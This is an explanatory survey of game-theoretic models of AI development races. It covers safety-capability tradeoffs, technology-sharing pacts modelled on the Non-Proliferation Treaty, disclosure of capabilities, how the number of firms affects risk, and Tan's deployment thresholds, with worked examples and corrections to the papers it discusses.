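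Safety research can backfire too, because a safer technology is more tempting to use. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is 0.3, the states refrain from using their most capable versions when the risk, δ₀, is above about 20%, and always use them when it is below about 17%. Cutting δ₀ from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk from about 4% to about 17%. Further cuts would lower the total risk, since the states would already be using the riskiest versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results are good enough to make a large difference. Lowering enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in the model.

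### Trading knowledge for restraint

If a capable laggard is dangerous because it expects to lose, the leader could try to make losing less painful. Stafford and Trager study such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In this model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research may produce an advance in AI, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any advance might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Nobody knows beforehand how many advances it will take to reach transformative AI.

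Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them never changes. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge that the leader has already tested, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

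The pact enforces itself because the laggard always stays close enough to resume the race. Paying the laggard in cash may not work, because the leader's advantage then keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying earlier still, and so on, until they never make the deal. The deal fails this way when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, cash works but sharing does not.

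When ordinary advances are worth little, a trailing state that is far enough behind either gives up or accepts the pact. When they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the size of the gap becomes critical. In Stafford and Trager's example, a piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of success. One advance in ten is transformative AI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and costs the loser 4.

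The pact then works only if the leader is exactly two advances ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking it and prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its knowledge to itself.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If defeat meant a loss of 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would no longer fear defeat enough to share. But if ordinary advances are too valuable, neither side will give up what it could gain by racing.

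Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected, including some that could have built a bomb within years. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

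The evidence that the trade itself achieved this is mixed. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek the bomb, though one also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Alliances with nuclear powers protected many of the countries that abstained. The nuclear powers already had their weapons, so the treaty did not have to hold while a race was being decided. The idea has lasted even so, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists sharing AI resources and technology as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront.

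The pact does little to reduce the risk that transformative AI itself causes a catastrophe. In the model, accidents happen only during development, and the finished system is simply a prize. The pact removes a competitor, so the leader has less reason to hurry, but the leader still builds the system. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

### Two states, known capabilities and a known danger

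Adding a third state to the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not overturn its results. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Stafford and colleagues still suspect that more states would add risk, because each has a smaller chance of being the one to master the technology.

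Both models also assume that rivals can see each other's progress, but the pact can survive without this. In one version, the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is researching in secret, and the pact still holds in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do more harm. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but it fails if the leader has been unlucky and has nothing new to share. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has no version with hidden capabilities. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a state that overestimates its rival may take more risk than it needs to. Openness is not always safer, because it could help a weak laggard that would have waited become a capable one that gambles.

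The assumption that everyone knows the danger is the hardest to defend. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 study found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns. If the laggard in the first example above believes that δ₀ is 0.05 when it is really 0.11, it thinks that 5 in 14 of its decisive attempts would be catastrophes, which makes gambling look better than waiting even at an enmity of 0.5. The total risk then rises from 7% to 41%, just as it would if the laggard understood the danger and hated its rival.

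## What rivals know about each other's progress

In the two-state models above, each state can usually see how far its rival has got. Real developers hide much of this. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme ran in secret, and AI companies build models that outsiders don't see until release. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager ask whether a race becomes safer when states know more about each other. They keep the payoffs of the 2013 Oxford model and its three versions, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They change its rule that the best performer always wins.

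### Adding luck to the race

The new model has two states. If one leads by *d* in performance, which is still capability minus safety, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, any lead wins for certain, and the 2013 model returns. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when it improves on something that already exists.

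Two equally capable states who know they are equal show why decisiveness is dangerous. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. As in the 2013 model, the gain is that increase times *es*, and the loss is ε times the state's chance of winning anyway, here one half. The two balance at

*s* = 2/(*em*), or 1 if *m* is no more than 2/*e*.

With an enmity of 0.9, both states take full precautions when *m* is 2, but only 44% of them when *m* is 5 and 22% when it is 10. A higher *m* makes the race more decisive, so cutting corners helps a state more. Both states therefore cut more corners, and neither gets ahead.

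### Close rivals and distant ones

The same reasoning applies to states of unequal capability. The next table gives the risk of catastrophe when both capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9. The figures follow from the article's rules but do not appear in it.

| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| *m* = 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| *m* = 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
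| *m* = 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Disclosure therefore reduces competition when states discover a wide gap, because the laggard can hardly win by cutting corners and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. States that discover they are close instead cut safety sharply. Both effects almost disappear at *m* = 2, because neither state gains much from cutting corners whatever it learns.

The right-hand column also shows why more decisive races are usually, but not always, more dangerous. With a gap of 1, raising decisiveness, *m*, from 5 to 20 makes the race safer because a reckless laggard no longer wins by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, unless the risk is zero, it rises with decisiveness when states know only their own capability or nobody's. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. In their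 simulations, the risk climbs steeply, then declines slightly once *m* passes about 20.

### Whether openness is safer than secrecy

Nobody can choose to disclose only the wide gaps, so the best policy depends on which effect is larger on average. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information is riskier when *m* is below 6, because a state that suspects it is behind keeps taking risks, while public information is riskier above 6, because close rivals know they are close.

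Even in an extremely decisive race, public information is not always riskier. When µ is at least *e* + 1, where *e* is enmity, it is riskier only if µ exceeds [(*e* + 1)² + *e*²]/(3*e*). (The article prints the first square as a cube, but the 2013 formulas give a square.) At an enmity of 0.5 the threshold is about 1.67. At an enmity of 1, every µ in this range exceeds the threshold.

Complete ignorance remains the safest condition, as in 2013. If no state knows any capability, each takes precautions of

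*s* = µ/(2*eD*), or 1 if this is more than 1,

where *D* is the probability that the rival's capability, once luck has raised or lowered it, falls between 0 and µ. Without luck, *D* is 1 and the 2013 formula returns. With luck, *D* is smaller and both states are more careful. In the main example the risk is 20% under the 2013 rule and 1% when *m* is 5.

The claim about openness is less certain, because the article's formula for private information does not seem to solve the game it describes. The formula calculates a state's safety from *F*(*x*), the probability that a state of capability *x* would win if both states took equal precautions. It divides the area under *F* to the power *e*, up to *x*, by *F*(*x*) to the power *e*. But stronger states take more precautions than weaker ones, so *F*(*x*) is not their actual chance of winning.

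The private formula gives the wrong result when µ is almost 0. The two states are then practically equal and both know it, so a state learns nothing new from knowing its own capability. All three versions should therefore give the result for equal states, 2/(*em*). The formulas for the other two versions do, but at an enmity of 1 the private formula gives about 1.39/*m* instead of 2/*m*, which makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is.

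Solving the private game numerically changes the order in the article's own example.

| µ = 1.44, *e* = 0.9 | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule (any lead wins) | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| *m* = 5, article's formulas | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| *m* = 5, solved numerically | 1% | about 31% | 39% |

At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, openness is safer under the 2013 rule, with a 42% risk of disaster compared with 56% under secrecy. When *m* is 5, secrecy is safer under the numerical solution, with a risk of about 7% compared with 11% under openness. Luck improves safety most among states that know only their own capability, because a state can no longer overtake many rivals by cutting safety very slightly.

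These two spot checks cast doubt on a general rule that openness is safer in uncertain races, though results may differ at other values. Neither the two effects of disclosure nor the danger of decisive races between close rivals depends on the faulty formula.

### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. A losing developer may still test or release a dangerous system, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for part of total safety. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness and spends less on safety. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, the 20% risk in the table above rises to 56%. The losing state is also likely to be the weaker and less careful one.

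In another version, states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A very worried state takes fewer precautions when its rival is less worried than when its rival is equally worried. Learning that a rival is less worried can therefore be as damaging as learning that it is close in the race.

### The race for the atomic bomb

The article's main example is the wartime race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a bomb, ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra spending would speed up the work, so decisiveness was low, and physicists still published openly. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they knew roughly what a bomb required. American spending then grew enormously, and in July 1945 the project carried out Trinity, the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller had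 feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Several details in the article need correcting. The estimate of 44 tons was for natural uranium and the one-pound estimate was for uranium-235, so the range reflects different materials as well as ignorance. The article says scientists published major results "as late as 1942", but also dates American concealment to about 1940. The earlier date fits better with the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov's inference in 1942 that the silence of Western journals was a sign of a secret bomb project. The article gives no source for its statement that Teller privately urged the government to delay. It also says Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that, had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb", but its source is a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, published after Roosevelt died in April 1945.

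A larger problem is that Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, so uncertainty about German progress can explain the project's early haste but not its decision to go ahead with the test. The article acknowledges in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear. The growth in spending is weak evidence too, because a project can spend more on speed without taking less care. The case does show that people who hurry because they fear a rival's hidden progress may regret it when they learn how far the rival had actually got.

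A later case comes closer to testing disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly and by 1961 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. That is plausible, but the Americans believed they were far behind, which in the model should have discouraged them from racing. They may have raced anyway because they expected a long competition in which they could catch up, while the model has only one round.

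### Showing progress and showing precautions

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise governments to recognize that disclosing capabilities can help or harm, and to beware of hype, because states that believe progress is rapid and certain will cut more corners. The warning about hype looks less apt now. The researchers dismissed talk of imminent human-level AI by citing a survey that put even odds on it by 2060, and progress since then has been much faster than that suggests. Frontier companies now mostly improve on methods that already work, which by the researchers' account points to a more decisive race.

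A model's published test scores show rivals how capable it is, and so how close the race is, but not what precautions its developer is taking. In the article's game-theoretic model, states choose their precautions simultaneously and never see each other's, even when capabilities are public. The result is very different if one state shows its precautions first.

When two equally capable states race with *m* = 5 and an enmity of 0.9, each takes 44% of full precautions, and the risk of catastrophe is 56%. If one state can prove that it has taken full precautions and cannot undo them, its rival's best response is to take 81%, because the rival will probably win anyway and now has more to lose from an accident. The risk falls to about 14%. The careful state wins only 28% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.34 because far fewer races end in catastrophe.

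The proof must cover what the developer will do next as well as what it has done. If the careful state could secretly change its mind, its best response to a rival at 81% would be to cut its own precautions to about 68%, and a rival that expected this would cut its precautions too. A safety report published once is weak evidence of what the developer will do next. An inspector with continuing access provides better evidence, but a developer may not be able to disclose how dangerous its model is without also revealing how capable it is.

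Rivals may also want to know how fast a developer is going. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them. If the delay is six months, a company that agreed to go at half speed but secretly goes at full speed gets three months of full-speed progress beyond the agreed pace before its rival notices. Longer delays make restraint harder to sustain, unless the danger is so great that companies hold back whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to track unreleased models.

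Faster news about rivals' conduct can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped developing. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, since a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fast enough news solves this problem. But when each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, modestly faster news can make matters worse, because each then prefers to wait to learn that the other has stopped.

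## The number of firms and the resources they hold

In the models above, rivals start with some capability and decide how much of it to give up for safety. But companies' progress also depends on chips and researchers, and those used to go faster are not available for making a system safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this tradeoff. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

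In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and raises the risk of catastrophe once it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though it has a negative expected value for them. Whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms exceeds that same critical number.

The small model below is this reference's own. It reproduces these results, but its formulas and numbers do not come from the paper.

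### How a firm divides its budget

Suppose *N* firms split a fixed pool of resources equally. Each spends a fraction *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. AGI can arrive at any moment, and a firm's chance of being first is proportional to what it spends on speed. On average, AGI would take one year if the whole pool went into speed and four years if a quarter of it did.

The risk that the first AGI causes a catastrophe equals *x*, the share its developer spends on speed, so a firm that spends 20% on speed runs a 20% risk if it wins. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. A payoff a year away counts for about 5% less than an immediate one.

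A firm that reaches AGI now has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*x*, because it gets 1 with probability 1 − *x* and −1 with probability *x*. If it does not, the race continues, and the firm's expected payoff from continuing is *U*.

Spending slightly more on speed, by ε, makes the firm more likely to swap *U* for 1 − 2*x*, a gain proportional to ε(1 − 2*x* − *U*). It also makes the firm's own AGI more dangerous. A catastrophe would cost the winner 2 (the lost prize plus the harm), so the expected loss is proportional to 2ε*x*. The gain and the loss balance at

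*x* = (1 − *U*)/4.

A firm that expects nothing from the race therefore spends a quarter of its resources on speed. It spends less if it expects the race to go well for it and more if it expects it to go badly.

When AGI arrives, each firm has a one in *N* chance of winning, so the arrival is worth (1 − *x*)/*N* − *x* to it. *U* is that amount times *x*/(*x* + 0.05), which allows for the wait. With two firms, the arrival is worth 0.18 to each and *U* is 0.15, so each spends 21% on speed.

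Adding firms lowers *U*, because a firm that isn't first now is less likely to be first later. Every firm then has more reason to hurry, so *x* rises. Because the pool of resources is unchanged, total speed rises in proportion to *x*, and the risk from whichever firm wins rises too. That extra risk lowers *U* again and pushes *x* up slightly further, until both stop changing.

| Firms | Share spent on speed (and risk) | Average wait for AGI | Value to each firm when AGI arrives |
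|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 years | 0.77 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 years | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 years | −0.13 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3 years | −0.23 |

More than half of the increase in risk comes with the second firm.

### The critical number of firms

The critical number of firms in this example is three. With two firms, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, but with five, each expects to lose and would prefer that nobody built it.

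Dziuda gives the reason they continue in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and "hope to be the one that wins". (Tan also finds firms racing at a negative expected value, by a different route.)

With five firms, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If all five race, each can expect −0.11 after allowing for the wait. If one stops while the other four keep racing, it can expect −0.23, because it gives up its chance of the prize but still faces most of the danger. If all five stop, each gets 0, but any one of them could then expect 0.27 by racing alone.

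Firms that fear a catastrophe more spend less on speed, but they still race. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good. Five firms then spend about 5% on speed instead of 28%, and the risk also falls to 5%. The critical number of firms falls from 3 to 2.1, so even three firms would now race although each expects to lose by it.

That result assumes that precautions can remove nearly all the risk. If even the most careful developer ran a 10% risk of such a catastrophe, a firm with no rivals would have an expected payoff of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from building AGI, so it would not build it. All five firms could then stop, and none would gain by starting again.

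### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, because the firms spend more on speed in total even if they become more careful. The next table shows how the risk changes when every firm has a tenth of its original resources, or ten times as much.

| Firms | A tenth | Original | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
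| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 30.9% |

More resources bring the end of the race closer, so firms discount its outcome less. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain from that outcome, so the value of continuing rises and each can take more care. With five firms, each expects a loss, and the value of continuing falls further below zero. Each firm then hurries more, because arriving first is its only chance of a good result.

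Changing a lone firm's resources has a large effect on the risk. With two or more firms, even a tenfold change in resources shifts the risk by at most a little over three percentage points, less than adding a second firm does. Cutting resources affects the timing far more. With five firms, cutting resources to a tenth lengthens the average wait from under 4 years to about 38. The delay itself doesn't lower the risk in this example, because a given share of resources always provides the same amount of safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower development can be much safer.

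### Which policies help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. Resource limits are the clearest case of a policy whose effect depends on the number of firms. In the example, they lower the risk among five firms but raise it between two.

Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in safety as well as capability. In the example, merging the five firms into two with the same total resources lowers the risk from 28% to 21%, and merging them into one lowers it to 12%. Giving the single firm ten times the resources lowers it below 5%. However, the example has no customers, so it leaves out how a monopoly would harm them.

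According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the two-firm example, the best commitment for one firm is to spend 17% on speed instead of 21%. Its rival then cuts back to 20%, and the risk falls to 19%. The rival's payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.19, while the committing firm's rises by less than 0.01. With five firms, the best commitment by one of them lowers the risk by less than a percentage point.

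A rule that binds every firm has a much larger effect. If all five firms had to limit their spending on speed to about 5%, the risk would fall to 5%, and each firm's expected payoff would rise from −0.11 to 0.07. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to give up safety.

When one laboratory shows a little restraint, its rivals may speed up. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only if the prize for leadership is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whoever wins, where *N* is the number of laboratories. With three laboratories, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

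In that model's main illustration, a larger cut by one laboratory does slow its rivals, but catastrophe remains more likely than not. When one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut as the first, it would fall to 6%.

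The last policy is a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. UChicago Harris reports that it could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Suppose such a project joins the race with as many resources as the five firms combined and devotes 5% of them to speed. The risk falls from 28% to 24%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the 15% of races that the public project wins, because the private firms hardly change what they do. They would have more reason to slow down if the project promised them a share of the benefits.

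### Whether more firms always mean more danger

The case for consolidation depends on more firms being more dangerous. The 2013 Oxford model usually gives that result, but *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, gives the opposite result once there are at least two developers. In its model, developers choose how tightly to restrain a technology. Looser restraint makes a product stronger in the contest for a prize, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restrained product passes an unknown threshold. A lone developer is safest, two are the most dangerous, and adding more reduces the danger. Polborn proves this for prizes no larger than the loss from a catastrophe.

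In one of his examples, the prize is a tenth as large as that loss, and the strongest product has a very good chance of winning. The risk in the best equilibrium is 42% with two developers and about 34% with ten. (Polborn's formula gives 21% for ten, but it rules out only very small changes in restraint. At 21%, a developer would gain by making its product 10% stronger.)

The two models differ in which firms' carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, every product is in use and any one of them can cause it. A developer that loosens its restraint from the common level therefore bears the whole added risk however many rivals it has, while a small edge is less likely to win against nine rivals than against one. In a race to be first, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins, so extra rivals reduce both the expected harm from carelessness and the benefit of speed.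 The remaining effect of extra rivals is to make waiting less attractive.

Which model fits better depends on the source of the danger. If the first AGI is the main threat, extra developers add risk. If the threat comes from many competing systems in use at once, the case for merging companies is weaker, though a single developer is still safest in both models.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources matters less. A new company may bring its own money and chips, but if every firm in the worked example does so, the risk still rises with the number of firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also gives each laboratory its own computing power. In its main illustration, the share of computing power that goes to capability research rises from 11% with two laboratories to 50% with three and 95% with four, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then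 81%.

Those figures assume that each laboratory's system becomes less dangerous as the number of laboratories grows, so that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If the danger of each system doesn't change, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

Firms may also have reasons to wait that models of a pure race leave out. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when companies deploy a risky AI. The advantage of moving first can make them deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few enter the market.

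The claim that no firm will stop alone is the most fragile, because it assumes that each firm chooses once and for all. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms see immediately when a rival has stopped for good. As the danger grows, the firms reach a point where each would stop if its rivals' technology advanced no further. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rivals will see it and stop too. This holds for any number of firms, provided each knows the others are rational.

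## A model in which a larger catastrophe does not deter

In most of the models above, developers who fear a catastrophe more also take more care, even if they keep racing. Tan (December 2025, revised May 2026) argues that in one kind of race the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. His model deals with a narrower question than the others, namely how valuable an AGI must become before a state deploys it.

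### How the cost of a catastrophe cancels

Two states are developing AGI, and either can deploy its system at any time. The first deployment ends the race. The state that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower, regardless of which was ahead before.

The AGI has an economic value, *V*, which moves up and down at random as the technology develops. Deploying it costs the leader *I*. With probability π (pi) the AGI works as intended. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe, which costs each state *D*. If the AGI works, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader keeps the rest. The leader's expected payoff is therefore

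(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Tan expects *S* to be close to 0, because he assumes the first AGI would give its owner military, political and economic dominance. He also assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly, but never reaches 1.

A state wants to deploy first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it disappears when they are set equal. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, which gives a deployment threshold of

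*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

In Tan's model, the winner's advantage is (1 − 2*S*)*V*, and a state deploys as soon as its expected winner's advantage covers the cost of deployment. The state ignores the harm from a catastrophe because it expects to suffer the same harm if its rival deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Of the two parts of perceived risk, only the probability of a catastrophe affects the threshold, because the harm it would do cancels out of the formula. If *S* is 0 and *I* is 1, the threshold is 2 when π is 0.5, 10 when π is 0.1 and 100 when π is 0.01. A state with a very unreliable AGI does wait longer, but only because the AGI is unlikely to benefit it.

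Tan lists as a simplification the assumption that the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is the same for both states, but the deployment threshold doesn't depend on that assumption. Each state compares two of its own payoffs, and its own *D* is in both, so it drops out of the comparison. A state that puts *D* at 10 and a rival that puts it at 1,000 would deploy at the same threshold.

### The suicide region

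A second threshold marks the point at which deployment is worth its full expected cost, including the catastrophe. The leader's payoff is above 0 only if *V* is greater than

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

Tan calls this the survival threshold. When it is higher than the deployment threshold, he calls the range between them the suicide region. In this region, each state deploys to avoid being second, although it expects a loss from deploying.

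Suppose *S* is 0, π is 0.5 and *I* is 1. The deployment threshold is then 2 for any *D*, while the survival threshold rises from 12 to 102 as *D* rises from 10 to 100. If *D* is 100 and the AGI is worth 20, deploying has an expected payoff of 10 − 50 − 1 = −41. The state still deploys, because letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −50.

The region widens as *D* grows, in this example by exactly the same amount. Both states deploy at a value of 2 in every case, so fear doesn't speed up the race. A larger *D* only increases the loss they accept by deploying.

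Economists had studied such races before without finding this result. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) describes two identical firms competing for an asset that goes entirely to the first to invest. Each tries to invest just before the other, until both are ready to invest as soon as they expect any profit. Competition removes the expected profit but does not push the firms into an expected loss, because a firm that stays out loses nothing. In Tan's model, a state that stays out loses (1 − π)*D*, so it will accept any smaller loss to be first. If *D* and *S* are both 0, his two thresholds are equal, as in the ordinary case.

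For the suicide region to exist, the deployment threshold must be below the survival threshold. Rearranging the two formulas gives the condition

*D* > *SI*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)].

Tan's May 2026 draft still has a different condition, *D* > [π*V*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*]/(1 − π). This cannot be right, because it depends on *V* and neither threshold does. When *S* is 0, it determines whether one particular value of AGI is below the survival threshold, not whether the region exists. The corrected condition supports Tan's point more strongly. If the winner takes everything, any *D* above 0 creates a suicide region. In the example, *D* must exceed 1 if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and 4 if it gets 40%.

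Tan sees support for the model in the fact that the United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

A Lowy Institute article makes the argument informally, but the states it describes race because they think defeat would be worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal model doesn't assume this. A follower whose rival deploys a safe AGI gets *SV*, which is never below 0, so it is far better off than after a catastrophe. If the follower also lost something in defeat, such as its sovereignty, the deployment threshold would fall by the size of that loss when *S* is 0. With a loss of 2 or more, a state in the example would deploy an AGI with no economic value.

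### The saviour premium

So far, both states' systems have been equally safe. Tan next considers a state that believes its own AGI would work with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. With *S* at 0, the state's gain from leading instead of following is

π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium. It is the expected harm that the state thinks it would prevent by deploying before a more careless rival. It grows with *D*, so here a greater fear of catastrophe makes the state deploy sooner. The deployment threshold falls to

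[*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self.

Suppose the state thinks it has a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival a 40% chance, and *I* is still 1. The threshold is 2 if *D* is 0, 1 if *D* is 5 and 0 if *D* is 10. When *D* is 10, the state would deploy an AGI with no economic value, just to keep its rival from deploying one. If *D* is 100, the threshold would be 0 even if the state thought it was only one percentage point safer than its rival.

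Tan's conclusion that the actors most worried about a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race holds only for actors who think they are safer than their rivals. A state that gives itself 40% and its rival 50% has a threshold of 27.5 when *D* is 100, compared with 2.5 when *D* is 0, so fear of a catastrophe deters it. But few developers are likely to think they are less careful than their rivals, and Tan reads several company leaders' public justifications for racing as claims to be safer. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

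By the same reasoning, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. Such an accident would raise both states' estimates of *D*, which doesn't affect the deployment threshold if they think they are equally safe and lowers it if each thinks it is safer than the other. He makes an exception for an accident bad enough that governments change the payoffs by law or treaty.

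But an accident could also change the other numbers. If it convinced both states that the chance of a safe deployment was 25% instead of 50%, the deployment threshold in the example would double from 2 to 4. If the accident happened to the state that had thought itself safer, it might remove the saviour premium altogether.

### What happens if a state waits

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, where fear of a shared disaster does restrain both sides. A first strike succeeds with probability π, by destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, and otherwise leads to a disaster costing *D*. If neither side strikes, both survive, so waiting has a payoff of about 0. A state then strikes only if a successful strike is worth more than

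[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

This threshold rises with *D* and with the certainty of retaliation. Tan argues that the AGI race has no second strike, and that a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

The nuclear threshold is the survival threshold with *S* set to 0, so the same numbers again give 12 and 102. Both thresholds compare acting with a world in which nobody acts, whereas the deployment threshold compares acting with a world in which the rival acts. The two races therefore differ because of what each state expects to happen if it waits. A nuclear power that was certain of an imminent attack would gain no safety from waiting either.

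Tan's follower is always a state whose rival has deployed. Nowhere in the deployment threshold does he compare leading with a future in which neither state deploys. To see how much this matters, suppose that if a state holds back, there is a probability *q* that nobody deploys, which has a payoff of 0. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −(1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D* when *S* is 0, and the deployment threshold becomes

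[*I* + *q*(1 − π)*D*]/π.

The next table gives this threshold for the earlier example. The formula and figures are not in Tan's paper but follow from his payoffs.

| Chance that nobody deploys if this state holds back | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Tan's AGI race) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 3 | 12 |
| 10% | 3 | 12 | 102 |
| 100% (Tan's nuclear standoff) | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |

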